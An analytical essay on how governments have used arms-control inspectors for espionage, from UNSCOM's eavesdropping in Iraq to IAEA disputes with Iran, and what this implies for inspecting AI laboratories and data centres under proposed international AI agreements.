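UNSCOM had good reasons for this operation, and its chairman controlled it. But UNSCOM could not decode its recordings of the Iraqi president's bodyguards, so it gave the raw tapes to three governments, including one of Iraq's declared enemies, in return for translation. It had no practical way to stop an analyst in Tel Aviv or London from keeping a copy.

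In March 1998 the United States replaced the scanners with automatic devices that sent intercepted signals by satellite to the National Security Agency (NSA) in Maryland. TIME reported that officers of the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency entered Iraq as UNSCOM staff to install the devices. The US government gave Butler and Duelfer what it judged relevant to UNSCOM's work and kept the rest.

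The people involved give different reasons for the change. American officials said that Ekéus and Butler feared for inspectors caught with scanners. According to TIME, the British were tired of listening to thousands of hours of Arabic conversation, 99 per cent of it useless. Ritter accused Washington of pressing Britain and Israel to withdraw so that it could run the operation alone. He told Lynch that the Americans had "bullied their way in" and had not given UNSCOM a single briefing by the time he resigned in August. Butler said the claim that he had handed the function over to the Americans was "completely false".

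American officials replied that they had cut off only Ritter, not UNSCOM. They cited his marriage to a Russian and a Justice Department investigation into whether he had given classified information to Israel. Being cut off would explain why he saw no briefings, and it makes him a less reliable source for the claim that UNSCOM got nothing. Butler's denial is harder to accept, because the American officials themselves described an arrangement in which only the United States controlled the recordings. Some UNSCOM officials were so suspicious of what they were getting that the Americans invited them to Maryland to look at the raw material.

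### The antennas in the camera relays

On 2 March 1999, Gellman reported a more serious abuse. UNSCOM watched more than 300 Iraqi sites with video cameras, and inspectors had to drive out to collect the tapes until March 1996, when UNSCOM, with Iraq's consent, began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. According to Gellman's anonymous sources and the documents he cites, the American technicians who built the relays were intelligence operatives, and they hid antennas in the stations to pick up microwave transmissions between Iraqi army commanders. The system's chief designer worked for military intelligence, and at least two other technicians belonged to the CIA's clandestine service.

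Those links carried ordinary military traffic. One UNSCOM inspector told Gellman that the commission had no interest in the troop rotations of an Iraqi army corps. A US official said that Washington wanted its own access and did not want to depend on a multinational body that might stop operating. The CIA reportedly told Duelfer about the operation so that UNSCOM's headquarters would not interfere, but did not tell Ekéus or Butler.

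Ekéus did not believe the report. He pointed out that the relays stood in the open and that Iraqi counter-intelligence kept taking them apart, so Iraqi technicians should have found anything odd. Butler would not comment publicly, but associates quoted him as saying that if the story was true, he and Ekéus had "been played for suckers". The US government neither confirmed nor denied it. Springer, in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, stressed that this operation, unlike the earlier one, took place without UNSCOM's knowledge and did not serve its purposes.

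To support the claim, Gellman reported that UNSCOM technicians noticed short bursts of radio transmission from the ground whenever an American U-2 flew over, and that in May 1997 British intelligence asked the NSA about an Iranian report of American eavesdropping from the UN's Baghdad headquarters. But these details come from the same article as the claim itself, and Gellman attributes the Iranian report to unnamed sources. The operation probably took place, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the scanners.

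| | Portable scanners, 1996–97 | Automatic devices, 1998 | Antennas in camera relays, from 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic overheard | Iraqi security services | Iraqi security services | Links between army commanders |
| Who knew in UNSCOM | Ekéus and the inspectors involved | Butler, Duelfer and some staff | Duelfer, according to unnamed sources |
| Who held the recordings | Britain, Israel and the United States | The United States | The United States |
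| Evidence | US officials confirmed it | US officials confirmed it; who controlled it is in dispute | Unnamed officials and documents; Washington would not confirm it |

### What remains in dispute

It is still uncertain whether the United States used UNSCOM's intelligence to choose bombing targets. American and British forces struck Iraq for four days in December 1998 and hit the headquarters of security organisations that UNSCOM had been studying. They also destroyed the home of the man who ran both the concealment effort and Saddam Hussein's personal protection. American officials conceded to TIME that the devices had recorded details of possible targets but said these had helped "only moderately". The United States had many other ways to locate well-known headquarters.

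According to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, Ritter went further in a book that year, claiming that nine CIA officials were on an inspection team in Iraq during a coup attempt in June 1996 and might have organised it. The New York Times, which read the book before publication, noted that he did not prove everything he alleged. A White House spokesman denied that anyone had used intelligence gathered for UNSCOM to change the Iraqi regime.

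On 6 January 1999 Gellman (1999) cited confidants of Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, who said Annan had convincing evidence that UNSCOM had helped American eavesdropping. Annan's spokesman replied the same day that his office had "no evidence of any kind" (United Nations, *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM Assisting United States Intelligence*, 1999). But he also said that Annan did not oversee UNSCOM and could not see classified American intelligence, so the denial is weak evidence about what the Americans had done.

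Ekéus had become more critical by July 2002, when he told Swedish Radio that the United States had tried to learn how Iraq organised its security services and where Saddam Hussein was, according to *Iraq arms teams were 'manipulated'* (BBC News, 2002). Iraq's ambassador circulated the interview at the UN within weeks. His letter, *Ekeus accuses the United States of spying on Iraq* (Aldouri, 2002), presented Ekéus's complaint as a statement that the Americans had used UNSCOM to spy. That charge was stronger than the BBC's summary supports, but close to what American officials had already admitted.

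The Arms Control Association's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* records that Iraq had stopped the inspections in August 1998 and banned monitoring in October, and that the staff left just before the bombing in December. The revelations therefore did not end the inspections, but they made it much harder for UNSCOM to return. Iraq's government, which already wanted the inspectors gone, now had a partly true accusation to use against them, as South Korea's had in 1955.

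### What UNMOVIC changed

The Security Council asked a panel under Celso Amorim, Brazil's ambassador, how to restart inspections. Fourteen of its twenty members came from UNSCOM or the IAEA, so the panel had little reason to be hostile to inspectors. It recommended that the UN employ more inspectors directly, buy its own monitoring equipment where appropriate and make the relationship with intelligence providers "one-way only" (Amorim 1999, *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels*).

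UNMOVIC's chairman, the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, turned these ideas into an organisational plan, which the United Nations (2000) published in April 2000. The Council approved it a week later. It changed four things:

- **Employment.** Most staff would be UN employees under Article 100 of the UN Charter, which forbids them to seek or receive instructions from any government. Extra specialists would get UN contracts when Blix called on them. Governments could still lend experts free of charge, but only in special circumstances and with his express approval.
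- **Intelligence.** Apart from Blix himself, one office would be the only entry point for governments' intelligence. Its head could share sensitive material only with Blix and people he named. Nothing was to flow back.
- **Equipment.** A UNMOVIC division would install and maintain all equipment. Under UNSCOM, technicians on loan from the US government had built and serviced the camera relays.
- **Former inspectors.** UNSCOM staff on government contracts could not transfer automatically and had to compete for the new posts.

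The one-way rule had a gap, because Blix's staff could still talk to governments to clarify a report or indicate what interested them. An intelligence officer who hears that inspectors want to know more about a certain factory learns that they suspect it. UNMOVIC could hardly avoid this, since a government that knows nothing of the inspectors' interests cannot send them anything useful.

An intelligence officer can still apply for a UN job, and Poland and Canada would have had no trouble finding well-qualified candidates. But the new contract would have cut the ordinary ties that let information leak from UNSCOM. Inspectors no longer depended on a ministry at home for their salaries, and being debriefed by that ministry became a clear breach of their duties.

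UNMOVIC's inspectors worked in Iraq only from late November 2002 until mid-March 2003, when they left ahead of the American-led invasion. No government is known to have spied through inspectors' relays again in that time. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because UNSCOM's hidden antennas, if Gellman was right, had worked for well over two years before anyone reported them. Governments also had less need of inspectors as informants by then, with an invasion force assembling on Iraq's border.

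A less obvious drawback was that UNMOVIC depended on what governments chose to give it and could offer nothing in return. Blix said in the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating Inspections* that his contacts with national intelligence agencies had produced "nothing significant", but inspectors had not yet entered Iraq, so his remark does not show that the one-way rule discouraged governments from sharing intelligence. The Amorim panel thought that governments would share more if they trusted the inspectorate to protect their secrets.

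### How the chemical and nuclear inspectorates handle the problem

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, and the IAEA both employ their inspectors directly and forbid them to take instructions from governments. Unlike UNSCOM, both work under agreements that states have joined, and those agreements also give the host state several protections.

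| | OPCW | IAEA |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing an inspector | The host has 30 days to reject a name on the list and can object later, but not to an inspector already named for an inspection under way | The host must consent to each inspector and can withdraw consent; under the Additional Protocol, three months' silence counts as consent |
| Secrecy | Staff sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave | Staff may not disclose industrial secrets or other confidential information they learn at work |
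| Managed access | In a challenge inspection, the host may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit sample analysis | Under the Additional Protocol, the host may protect commercial secrets and information useful for making weapons |
| Breach of secrecy | The Director-General must discipline staff and may waive their immunity in serious cases | The agency can discipline staff and waive their immunity |

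Managed access reduces what an inspector could pass on, whoever employs him, but it does not let the host hide whatever it likes. A chemical plant that covers a control panel must still make every reasonable effort to show by other means that nothing forbidden is behind the cover. In nuclear inspections, the IAEA must still be able to do the checks it needs. The strictest form of managed access, used in challenge inspections, has had little use because no state requested such an inspection in the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

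The penalties are hard to enforce because an inspector who works for an intelligence service can go home before anyone finds out, and his government is unlikely to hand him over. The Chemical Weapons Convention also frees the OPCW from liability for its staff's breaches, so a company that loses a trade secret must seek compensation elsewhere.

The clearest example of the right of refusal came in September 2023, when Iran withdrew its consent to several IAEA inspectors. Rafael Grossi, the agency's Director General, said Iran had removed about a third of the agency's core group of most experienced inspectors for the country. He acknowledged that Iran's safeguards agreement formally allowed this but called it "disproportionate and unprecedented". Iran linked its decision to pressure from the United States and three European governments on the agency's Board of Governors.

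The rule did not require Iran to show that any of the inspectors had done anything wrong. A host that suspects an inspector of spying often cannot prove it without exposing its own sources, so requiring evidence would weaken the host's protection against spying. But without that requirement, a government can remove the inspectors who know its facilities best and call it an ordinary exercise of its rights.

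### Iran's charge that the IAEA helped Israel

Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, the day after the IAEA's Board declared Iran in breach of its obligations. TRT World's *Iran unleashes fury at IAEA chief* reported that Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baqaei, accused Grossi of making the agency "a partner to this unjust war of aggression". Iranian officials have since made several accusations that need separate answers.

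One accusation is that Grossi worked with Israel in secret. Euronews' *تخطى دوره الرقابي وساهم بإشعال الحرب* (2025) reports that Iranian media published what they called intelligence documents from inside Israel, which allegedly showed him cooperating with Israel since 2016 and in direct contact with Israel's representative at the IAEA. Even if the documents are genuine, such contact proves little, because Grossi was Argentina's ambassador to the IAEA in 2016 and ambassadors to the same organisation talk to each other. Evidence that he had given Israel confidential inspection data would be far more serious.

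In July 2025 Mahmoud Nabavian, deputy head of the Iranian parliament's national security committee, said that Iran had found "spy chips" in inspectors' shoes and claimed that Grossi had passed Iran's reports to Israel. *إيران*, an account of his interview in the Saudi newspaper Okaz, includes no inspector's name, no date and no description of a device. There is no good reason to believe the chip allegation until Iran lets an outside expert examine one of the chips.

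Nabavian had a stronger case when he complained that confidential information about Iran's programme appeared in newspapers before the agency had discussed it. The IAEA sends its reports on Iran to the governments on its Board, including the United States, and journalists often obtain them within hours. Nobody needs to recruit an inspector to get this information. The Korean commission also disclosed information lawfully, through reports that went to officers of the two opposing commands.

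According to Euronews, the agency responded by affirming its independence and professional neutrality. That response does not address the alleged documents or the chips. Grossi has also said that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic Iranian effort to build a weapon, which someone trying to justify an attack would not be expected to say. Iran treated his statement as a late admission that the earlier report had been biased.

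The dispute was still growing in autumn 2026. On 9 September the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council, the first such referral in twenty years, according to Shafaq News' *Tehran* (2026). Two days later Baqaei called the agency complicit in the "political preparation" of an illegal war. In early November Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, told Russia Today that Grossi had become an "obedient agent" of Iran's enemies and was giving them sensitive information. *Eslami Accuses IAEA Chief of Serving Iran's Adversaries*, published by Al-Ahed News, an outlet close to Iran's ally Hezbollah, reports the accusation but cites no document or example to support it.

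Baqaei's main argument is about how governments use the IAEA's findings and does not depend on any leak. Reporting that Iran has failed to account for uranium is part of the agency's job, even if a hostile government later quotes the report to defend an air strike. But Iran's fear has a practical basis, because inspectors describe buildings that its enemies have bombed. Iran has restricted access since the attacks, and the agency cannot say where some 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium are, according to ABC Color's *Irán acusa al director del OIEA de complicidad con el inicio* (2026).

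### Contracts, information rules or the host's consent?

Rules about information and equipment probably did the most to keep governments from using inspectors. Both of UNSCOM's eavesdropping operations depended on foreign control of the equipment or the recordings. If Ritter had been a UN employee in 1996, Israel and Britain would still have received the tapes, because UNSCOM could not decode them. A strict rule that intelligence could flow only to UNSCOM, not from it, would have stopped that, although UNSCOM would then have needed its own translators and code-breakers. The relays would have been much harder to bug if UNSCOM had bought them on the open market and had independent engineers check them.

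Employing inspectors directly helps mainly against routine leaks, such as the debriefing that an American official described as a matter of course. It would probably have made more difference in Vietnam, where the Canadian government ordered its officers to write their reports for allied readers, than in Iraq, where the worst abuse relied on deliberate deception. UNMOVIC introduced its contracts and its information rules together, so it is impossible to tell from its brief record what effect each had.

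The host's consent did little to expose spies. Iraq agreed to the camera relays and, according to Ekéus, regularly took them apart, but apparently found nothing. The agency lost experienced people through Iran's refusals in 2023, which did not prove that any of them were informants. Consent mattered much more for whether inspections happened at all. Amorim's panel conceded in 1999 that even the best system would be useless unless Iraq accepted it, and Iraq kept UNMOVIC's inspectors out for more than two years after the Security Council approved their new contracts and rules.

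## What could an inspector learn in an AI laboratory or data centre that a government would want?

The most valuable thing in an AI laboratory is the model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model. Anyone who copies them can run the model, but nobody can memorise them. An inspector could more easily bring back training methods and security weaknesses, because an expert can remember both. The inspector would also learn how many chips the host has, how they are arranged and perhaps what customers use them for.

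How much an inspector sees depends on the rule he is checking. Counting chips would expose little more than counting tanks did in Korea, but checking how a company trained a model could expose its most valuable secrets. No agreement yet lets one government's inspectors do either in a rival's laboratories.

### Five checks and what they expose

Companies train the largest AI models on thousands of specialised chips that run for months in data centres. Chips are easier to find and count than ideas, so most proposals for an international agreement on AI start with them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American think tank RAND, proposes that owners declare their chips and what they use them for. A verifier would check that the declared uses were real and followed the rules, that the declared chips did nothing else, and that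 nobody was hiding more chips.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants no one to build superintelligent AI until it is safe, has gone further and drafted a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban the largest training runs and restrict some research.

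The proposals contain five main checks:

| Check | What the inspector must see | What else comes into view | Who would want it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | The chips, their types and their identifying numbers | Floor plans, power supply, cooling, guards | Military planners; companies estimating a rival's capacity |
| Confirming a site's declared use | Chip logs, network traffic or power readings | Customer data and model weights, if the traffic is readable | Intelligence services interested in the customers |
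| Checking the size of a training run | The model's design, the amount of data, some of the code | Training methods | Anyone building a competing model |
| Testing a model | Its answers to the tester's questions | Unreleased abilities; ways around its safeguards | Rival developers; attackers |
| Interviewing staff | Researchers and their accounts of their work | Who knows what, who is unhappy, which experiments failed | Intelligence services looking for recruits; companies looking for staff |

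Chip counting could take inspectors into many buildings. Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to keep more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors might also compare a data centre with its building plans to check for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do, and they would learn the plans in the process.

A rival can already find large data centres with satellite and infrared images, so inspection would mostly add precise numbers. Baker and colleagues think these are much less sensitive than information about how the chips are used. They concede that an enemy could use a list of sites to choose targets, but point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. This argument is good for commercial data centres but weaker for military ones, because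 armed forces may not want a rival to know where all their chips are, according to *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report led from Oxford University. Even in peacetime, the locations could help someone plan a cyber attack.

Confirming a site's declared use is more intrusive, because the verifier has to know whether the chips are training a new model or running a finished one for customers. A power meter can roughly distinguish the two and exposes little else. A device that intercepts data passing between the chips can distinguish them much better, but only if the host leaves the data unencrypted or shares the key. That data can include customers' questions and the model's replies. If the customers include a ministry or an army, a foreign intelligence service may want these exchanges more than the model. Scher and colleagues expect that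 inspectors will at first need continuous physical access to the chips, so they would be stationed at data centres much as the Korean teams were at the ports.

The draft treaty measures the size of a training run in floating-point operations, the basic calculations a chip performs. It bans new runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

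The total says something about how the company built the model. A common rule of thumb is that a run takes six operations for each weight and each token, the word fragments from which a model learns:

operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

If an inspector knows that a training run took 10²⁴ operations and that the model has 100 billion weights, he can calculate that the company used about 1.7 trillion tokens. This reveals how the company divided its computing budget between a bigger model and more data, a design choice that competitors would like to know. To check that the company reported the total honestly, the inspector may have to repeat part of the training, which requires the code, the data and intermediate versions of the model.

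Scher and colleagues also want inspectors to confirm that monitored runs use only approved methods, since a new method would be evidence of forbidden research. Inspectors therefore have to be able to recognise a new method, and anyone qualified to do that can also understand it, remember it and explain it to engineers at home.

Testing a model can expose less, because a tester may only need to ask it questions, but he still learns what an unreleased model can do. If he gets it to help with a cyber attack, he has also found a way around its safeguards. The host may also learn from the test. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, points out that a test of what a model knows about biological weapons may contain dangerous knowledge, and that a company that sees the questions in advance can train its model to pass.

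Interviews are the easiest check to set up. Published contributor lists name 287 people for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini, and a violation that involved even a fraction of them would be hard to keep secret. But a researcher explaining why a project is lawful may also reveal how it works. Baker and colleagues would limit interviews to a narrow set of agreed questions. They also suggest regular in-person meetings between verifiers and employees to protect whistleblowers. Such meetings would give recruiters a better opportunity than Polish officers had in Korea, where they had no right to private interviews.

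Some proposals would show inspectors a laboratory's defences as well. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests that an international team visit developers to review their code, testing and security. If the team found a security weakness, its members would know about it before the developer could repair it.

### What a person can carry home

A Polish officer at Pusan could report that a Patton tank had arrived, but his report did not give Warsaw the tank or the knowledge to build one. Similarly, a rival could learn from a chip count how much the host could do, but it would still have to buy or make its own chips.

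Training methods are more useful to take home, because a description may be most of what a competitor needs. A single idea can greatly reduce the computation a model requires. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the operations needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Google's researchers published the transformer in 2017, but if a laboratory kept a similar discovery secret, an inspector who understood it could describe it in a few pages. An inspector could also save a rival months of work by reporting that an expensive experiment had failed.

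Modern models have hundreds of billions to trillions of weights, far too many for an inspector to write down. At two bytes each, a trillion weights take up two terabytes, which would fit on a portable drive and take a little over half an hour to copy at a gigabyte a second. The thief would need access to the computers that store them, or a device inside the building that could send them out. Copying leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft, whereas someone would have noticed a tank missing from Pusan.

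The inspectors' equipment may therefore be a bigger danger to the model weights than anything the inspectors could memorise. A monitoring device attached to AI chips would be much closer to the host's secrets than the camera relays that were reportedly bugged in Iraq.

Stolen weights also lose value over time, because the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, according to figures that Scher and colleagues use. After two years, a competitor could train an equally capable model with about a ninth of the computing, so a thief gains most from stealing a new model.

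Security weaknesses may be the most dangerous thing for an inspector to remember, because they can give his government access to everything else. He might notice that staff share a password, or that one door to the server room does not lock. His government's hackers could use what he noticed to copy the weights months later, and the host might never connect the theft with his visit.

Customer data falls between methods and weights in how easily an inspector could take it. They would have to copy a lot of data to take millions of conversations, but could simply remember that a foreign navy is a customer.

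### How the proposals treat spying by inspectors

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) quotes a historian of the IAEA who writes that states have always feared industrial spying by the agency's inspectors. It also quotes the agency's assurance that it knows of no substantiated leak of confidential safeguards information. A leak would embarrass the agency, and a government that had received secrets from an inspector would have had no reason to report it. Still, the assurance suggests that decades of inspection need not produce constant theft.

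Most writers on AI verification want to keep secrets away from human inspectors. Harack argues that people notice and remember what is around them, while programmers can write code that keeps and transmits only what a check requires. Both sides can read the code before it runs, but nobody can examine an inspector's mind. Baker and colleagues likewise want companies to declare their models, data and code through technology that lets the verifier test them without seeing them. Much of this technology still needs development, and until then they expect a determined state could get around it.

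They also list six largely independent ways to verify an agreement, one of which is "national intelligence activities", including human sources, intercepted communications and hacking. They prefer to leave this work to national services, because states already live with one another's spies, while an international agency with permission to spy would expose them to new risks. They note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies.

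This is a reasonable division of labour, but UNSCOM showed that it is hard to maintain. Baker and colleagues deliberately leave open whether a government or a third party should carry out the checks. Their proposal therefore does not settle whether the inspectors would be seconded, although secondment strongly influenced where information went in Korea, Vietnam and Iraq.

Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their treaty. They accept them because they believe a race to superintelligence could end in human extinction. Their draft relies on national intelligence agencies to help locate chips and specifically supports independent American and Chinese efforts to check compliance. The United States and China would be the first members of the council governing the agreement.

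Under such a treaty, everyone might expect an inspector to report to Washington or Beijing. That would remove much of the deception that made Canada's arrangement in Vietnam embarrassing. The information would be no less useful, though, and smaller countries would have to accept that two powerful governments might learn a lot about their data centres.

### Would leaks prevent an agreement or make it safer?

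Some states may refuse inspection because they fear what inspectors will learn. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff, in which a state has to reveal enough to prove it is keeping the rules, but a rival can exploit whatever else it reveals. They cite Saddam Hussein, who obstructed UNSCOM because he feared it would expose his security services.

Companies can object as well. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification system, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that American drug companies lobbied against one in the 1990s because they feared for their trade secrets. It also lists concern about Chinese espionage among the obstacles to an international AI agency. Another obstacle to verifying the biological convention, according to Harack and colleagues, was that the great powers thought secret violations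 were unlikely to threaten them seriously. Governments that believe AI could decide a war would have stronger reasons both to insist on inspection and to fear it.

The opposite view is that some mutual knowledge makes everyone safer. A government that cannot see what its rival is doing may assume the worst and build faster, or even consider attacking before the rival gets too far ahead. If it can see that the rival is keeping an agreement, it can safely keep the agreement too. Harack and colleagues make this argument with the prisoner's dilemma, a model in which two players would both gain by cooperating but each is tempted to cheat. When the players meet repeatedly, cooperation can last if each can detect and punish cheating. They also point out that inspection gives away no secrets if the other side's spies already know everything the inspectors might see.

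Mutual knowledge does not always reassure, though. An inspection might show that the other side is much further ahead than anyone thought, or that a government has been bluffing about its strength.

The case for openness is strongest for chip numbers. A rival that knows how many chips the host has can judge how large a secret project could be, but that knowledge alone does not help it build a better model. The case is weakest for training methods, because a leak would harm the treaty as well as the host. A country that obtained a more efficient method could achieve more with a small, hidden group of chips, which would make limits on computing power easier to evade.

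### Who can look inside now

Several kinds of outsiders gained or were promised access to AI companies in 2026. None of these arrangements is an international inspectorate, let alone one balanced between rival blocs, as the Korean commission was.

The deepest access is voluntary. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading American developers, promised outside evaluators access like an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says these evaluators will be able to watch models in training, follow decisions about building and releasing them, and talk to staff. That would cover much of what three of the five treaty checks require. The first firm Anthropic chose was Accenture, a consultancy with which it already had a joint business group. On the same day, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter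 with more than 100 signatories, argued that evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

In October Anthropic began giving employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, partly because details of its computing and training are commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore shows evaluators some of the information a rival would most want.

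The companies worry about leaks for much the same reason that governments do. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that they fear embedded evaluators could take proprietary information to competitors. One source said that, to judge a model's risk, an evaluator may need information that the laboratory considers a trade secret. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including the nonprofit METR, which now has agreements with both companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

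OpenAI had already dismissed three employees that autumn for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, as CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports. OpenAI disputed this. Contact with a rival government's inspectors would be far more sensitive than contact with these evaluators, whom OpenAI had said it wanted to work with.

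The White House accord of 29 September, also voluntary, encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the companies still have considerable control over what outsiders can see and publish.

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act, which lets it evaluate general-purpose AI models or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to a model, including its source code, and fine a company that refuses. But it enforces European law on companies that sell in Europe, and has no mandate to check whether the United States or China is keeping a treaty.

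The United States and China have agreed only to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other, both announced in September. In the statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House calls the subject "super intelligence" and Beijing calls it AI. On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). They can do that without letting anyone into a laboratory, but if a country described its tests in detail, the other side would also learn which dangers that country might miss.

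## Which access rules would limit what inspectors can take home?

No single rule would stop inspectors from taking secrets home. Having an international body employ inspectors and limiting their reporting would probably have made the most difference in the Canadian case in Vietnam, because Ottawa shared information through its delegates' ordinary duties. Those rules would have had less effect on the Polish officers in Korea, who were already working secretly for an intelligence service.

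In an AI data centre, a slow and closely watched data link could protect model weights, but training methods fit into a short note or an inspector's memory, so the host has to keep inspectors from seeing them. A sealed computer could do this by running the check and releasing only an agreed result. Researchers tested such a system on one of Google's models in 2026, but not in a facility owned by a party suspected of cheating.

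The table compares seven rules. None of them applied in full to the commissions in Korea and Vietnam, so the last three columns are inferences from history.

| Rule | Main leak it closes | Polish officers in Korea | Canadian delegation in Vietnam | Seaborn's missions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International employment | Routine reports and debriefings at home | Fewer spies, probably not none | Large change | Impossible in the same form |
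| Host refusal of named inspectors | Spies the host already suspects | Little change, as Seoul published no names | Little change, as Hanoi kept admitting Canadians | No change, as Hanoi wanted to see him |
| Managed access | Things inspectors see by chance | Less knowledge of American units | Little change, as Hanoi already gave guided tours | No change |
| Sealed analysis at the site | Raw data and training methods | No change | No change | No change |
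| Communications run by the inspectorate | Private channels home | Slower reports | Slower reports | He would have needed another channel |
| Declared and bounded reporting | Sharing beyond the treaty's subject | Little change | Large change | No answers to American questions |
| Separate messengers | Mixed loyalties | No change | No change | Someone else would have gone |

### Who employs the inspectors, and who can refuse them

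Under international employment, the inspectorate hires, pays and disciplines the inspectors, who report only to it. The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* forbids staff to tell any state or outside person what they learn about a member state. Each post has a written description of the confidential information its holder needs, and managers must consider how well inspectors have kept secrets when assessing their performance. For challenge inspections, which one state requests against another, the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* also keeps nationals of both states off the team.

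Like UNMOVIC's contracts, these rules make routine debriefings a breach of duty but do not keep out an intelligence officer who applies for the job. They could also weaken detection more for AI than for chemicals. If Americans and Chinese could not inspect each other's laboratories, the inspectorate would lose many of the people best able to recognise a disguised training run. Engineers from other countries could learn to do this, but some would hope to work for a leading AI company afterwards. The OPCW's secrecy agreements last for five years after an inspector leaves, which is longer than most AI secrets would stay valuable.

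The Canadian arrangement would have been much harder if an international inspectorate had employed the delegates. Robert MacKay's 1954 instructions, which asked delegates to write for allied readers, would have required them to break their contracts. Ottawa could still have recruited informants in secret, but its foreign ministry would not let the CIA question its officers, so it might not have been willing to do this. Seaborn could not have taken instructions from Ottawa, so Washington would have had to find another messenger or persuade the inspectorate to lend him.

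If an international body had hired the inspectors in Korea itself, it would probably have employed fewer Polish intelligence officers than Warsaw sent. But it is hard to say which body could have done this. The United Nations was the obvious candidate, but one of the two armies was fighting under its flag. The two sides nominated members separately because neither trusted the other's idea of a neutral. The United States and China would face the same problem if they tried to create a joint inspectorate for AI.

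A right of refusal lets the host government turn away particular inspectors. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host does not have to give a reason. An objection to an inspector the host has already accepted takes effect after 30 days. If refusals leave too few inspectors, the Director-General refers the matter to the Executive Council, a smaller body of member states.

The right to refuse individual inspectors is useful only against spies whom the host's counter-intelligence can identify. South Korea named nobody in its public accusation in 1955, and historians needed the Polish intelligence service's own files to identify its officers. Even if South Korea had rejected one of them, Poland could have sent another. Refusal can also remove the inspectors who are hardest to fool. The IAEA said the inspectors Iran rejected in 2023 had "unique knowledge in enrichment technology". An AI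 inspectorate might have only a few people who understand a particular company's training software, and the company's government would know which ones to refuse.

### What managed access can hide

Some of the managed-access measures in the Chemical Weapons Convention would suit a data centre. The host could cover screens and papers, and admit only one inspector to the most sensitive room. Inspectors could choose at random which buildings or computer racks to open, so that the host would not know which ones to prepare beforehand. These measures would reduce what inspectors learned by accident, such as a customer's name on a whiteboard or a weak lock on a server room.

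The access rules in the Chemical Weapons Convention would interfere little with counting chips, but they would make it much harder to check how a company trained a model. The Convention allows a host to log off its computers during a challenge inspection. Logging off hides office records at a chemical plant, where inspectors can still see the tanks and pipes, but at a data centre it would hide the activity they had come to check.

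The Convention's timetable is also too slow for software. A host can dispute the boundary of the site and need not let the team in until 108 hours after it lands. In Korea, two hours' notice was enough to empty a railway station. Chemicals can leave traces for more than 108 hours, but an engineer can stop a training run and delete its files in minutes. An AI agreement would therefore need tamper-resistant records that inspectors could examine later.

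Managed access could have reduced what Polish officers learned without ending their work. The Americans could have kept them on the docks and away from the roads inland, where they might have seen which units received the new equipment. North Vietnam's guided tours for Canadian teams were a crude version of managed access. Seaborn's impressions came from streets, shops and conversations, which managed access does not cover.

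### Sealed computers at the site

A sealed computer would let inspectors check a model without seeing its weights or code. Current versions depend on a secure enclave, a protected part of a chip that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. The chip signs a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the software it is running, using a key derived from secret numbers that the manufacturer built into it. Each party checks that this fingerprint matches the one it expects before sending in any data. The company can then load its model and the inspectors can load their test without either seeing the other's material.

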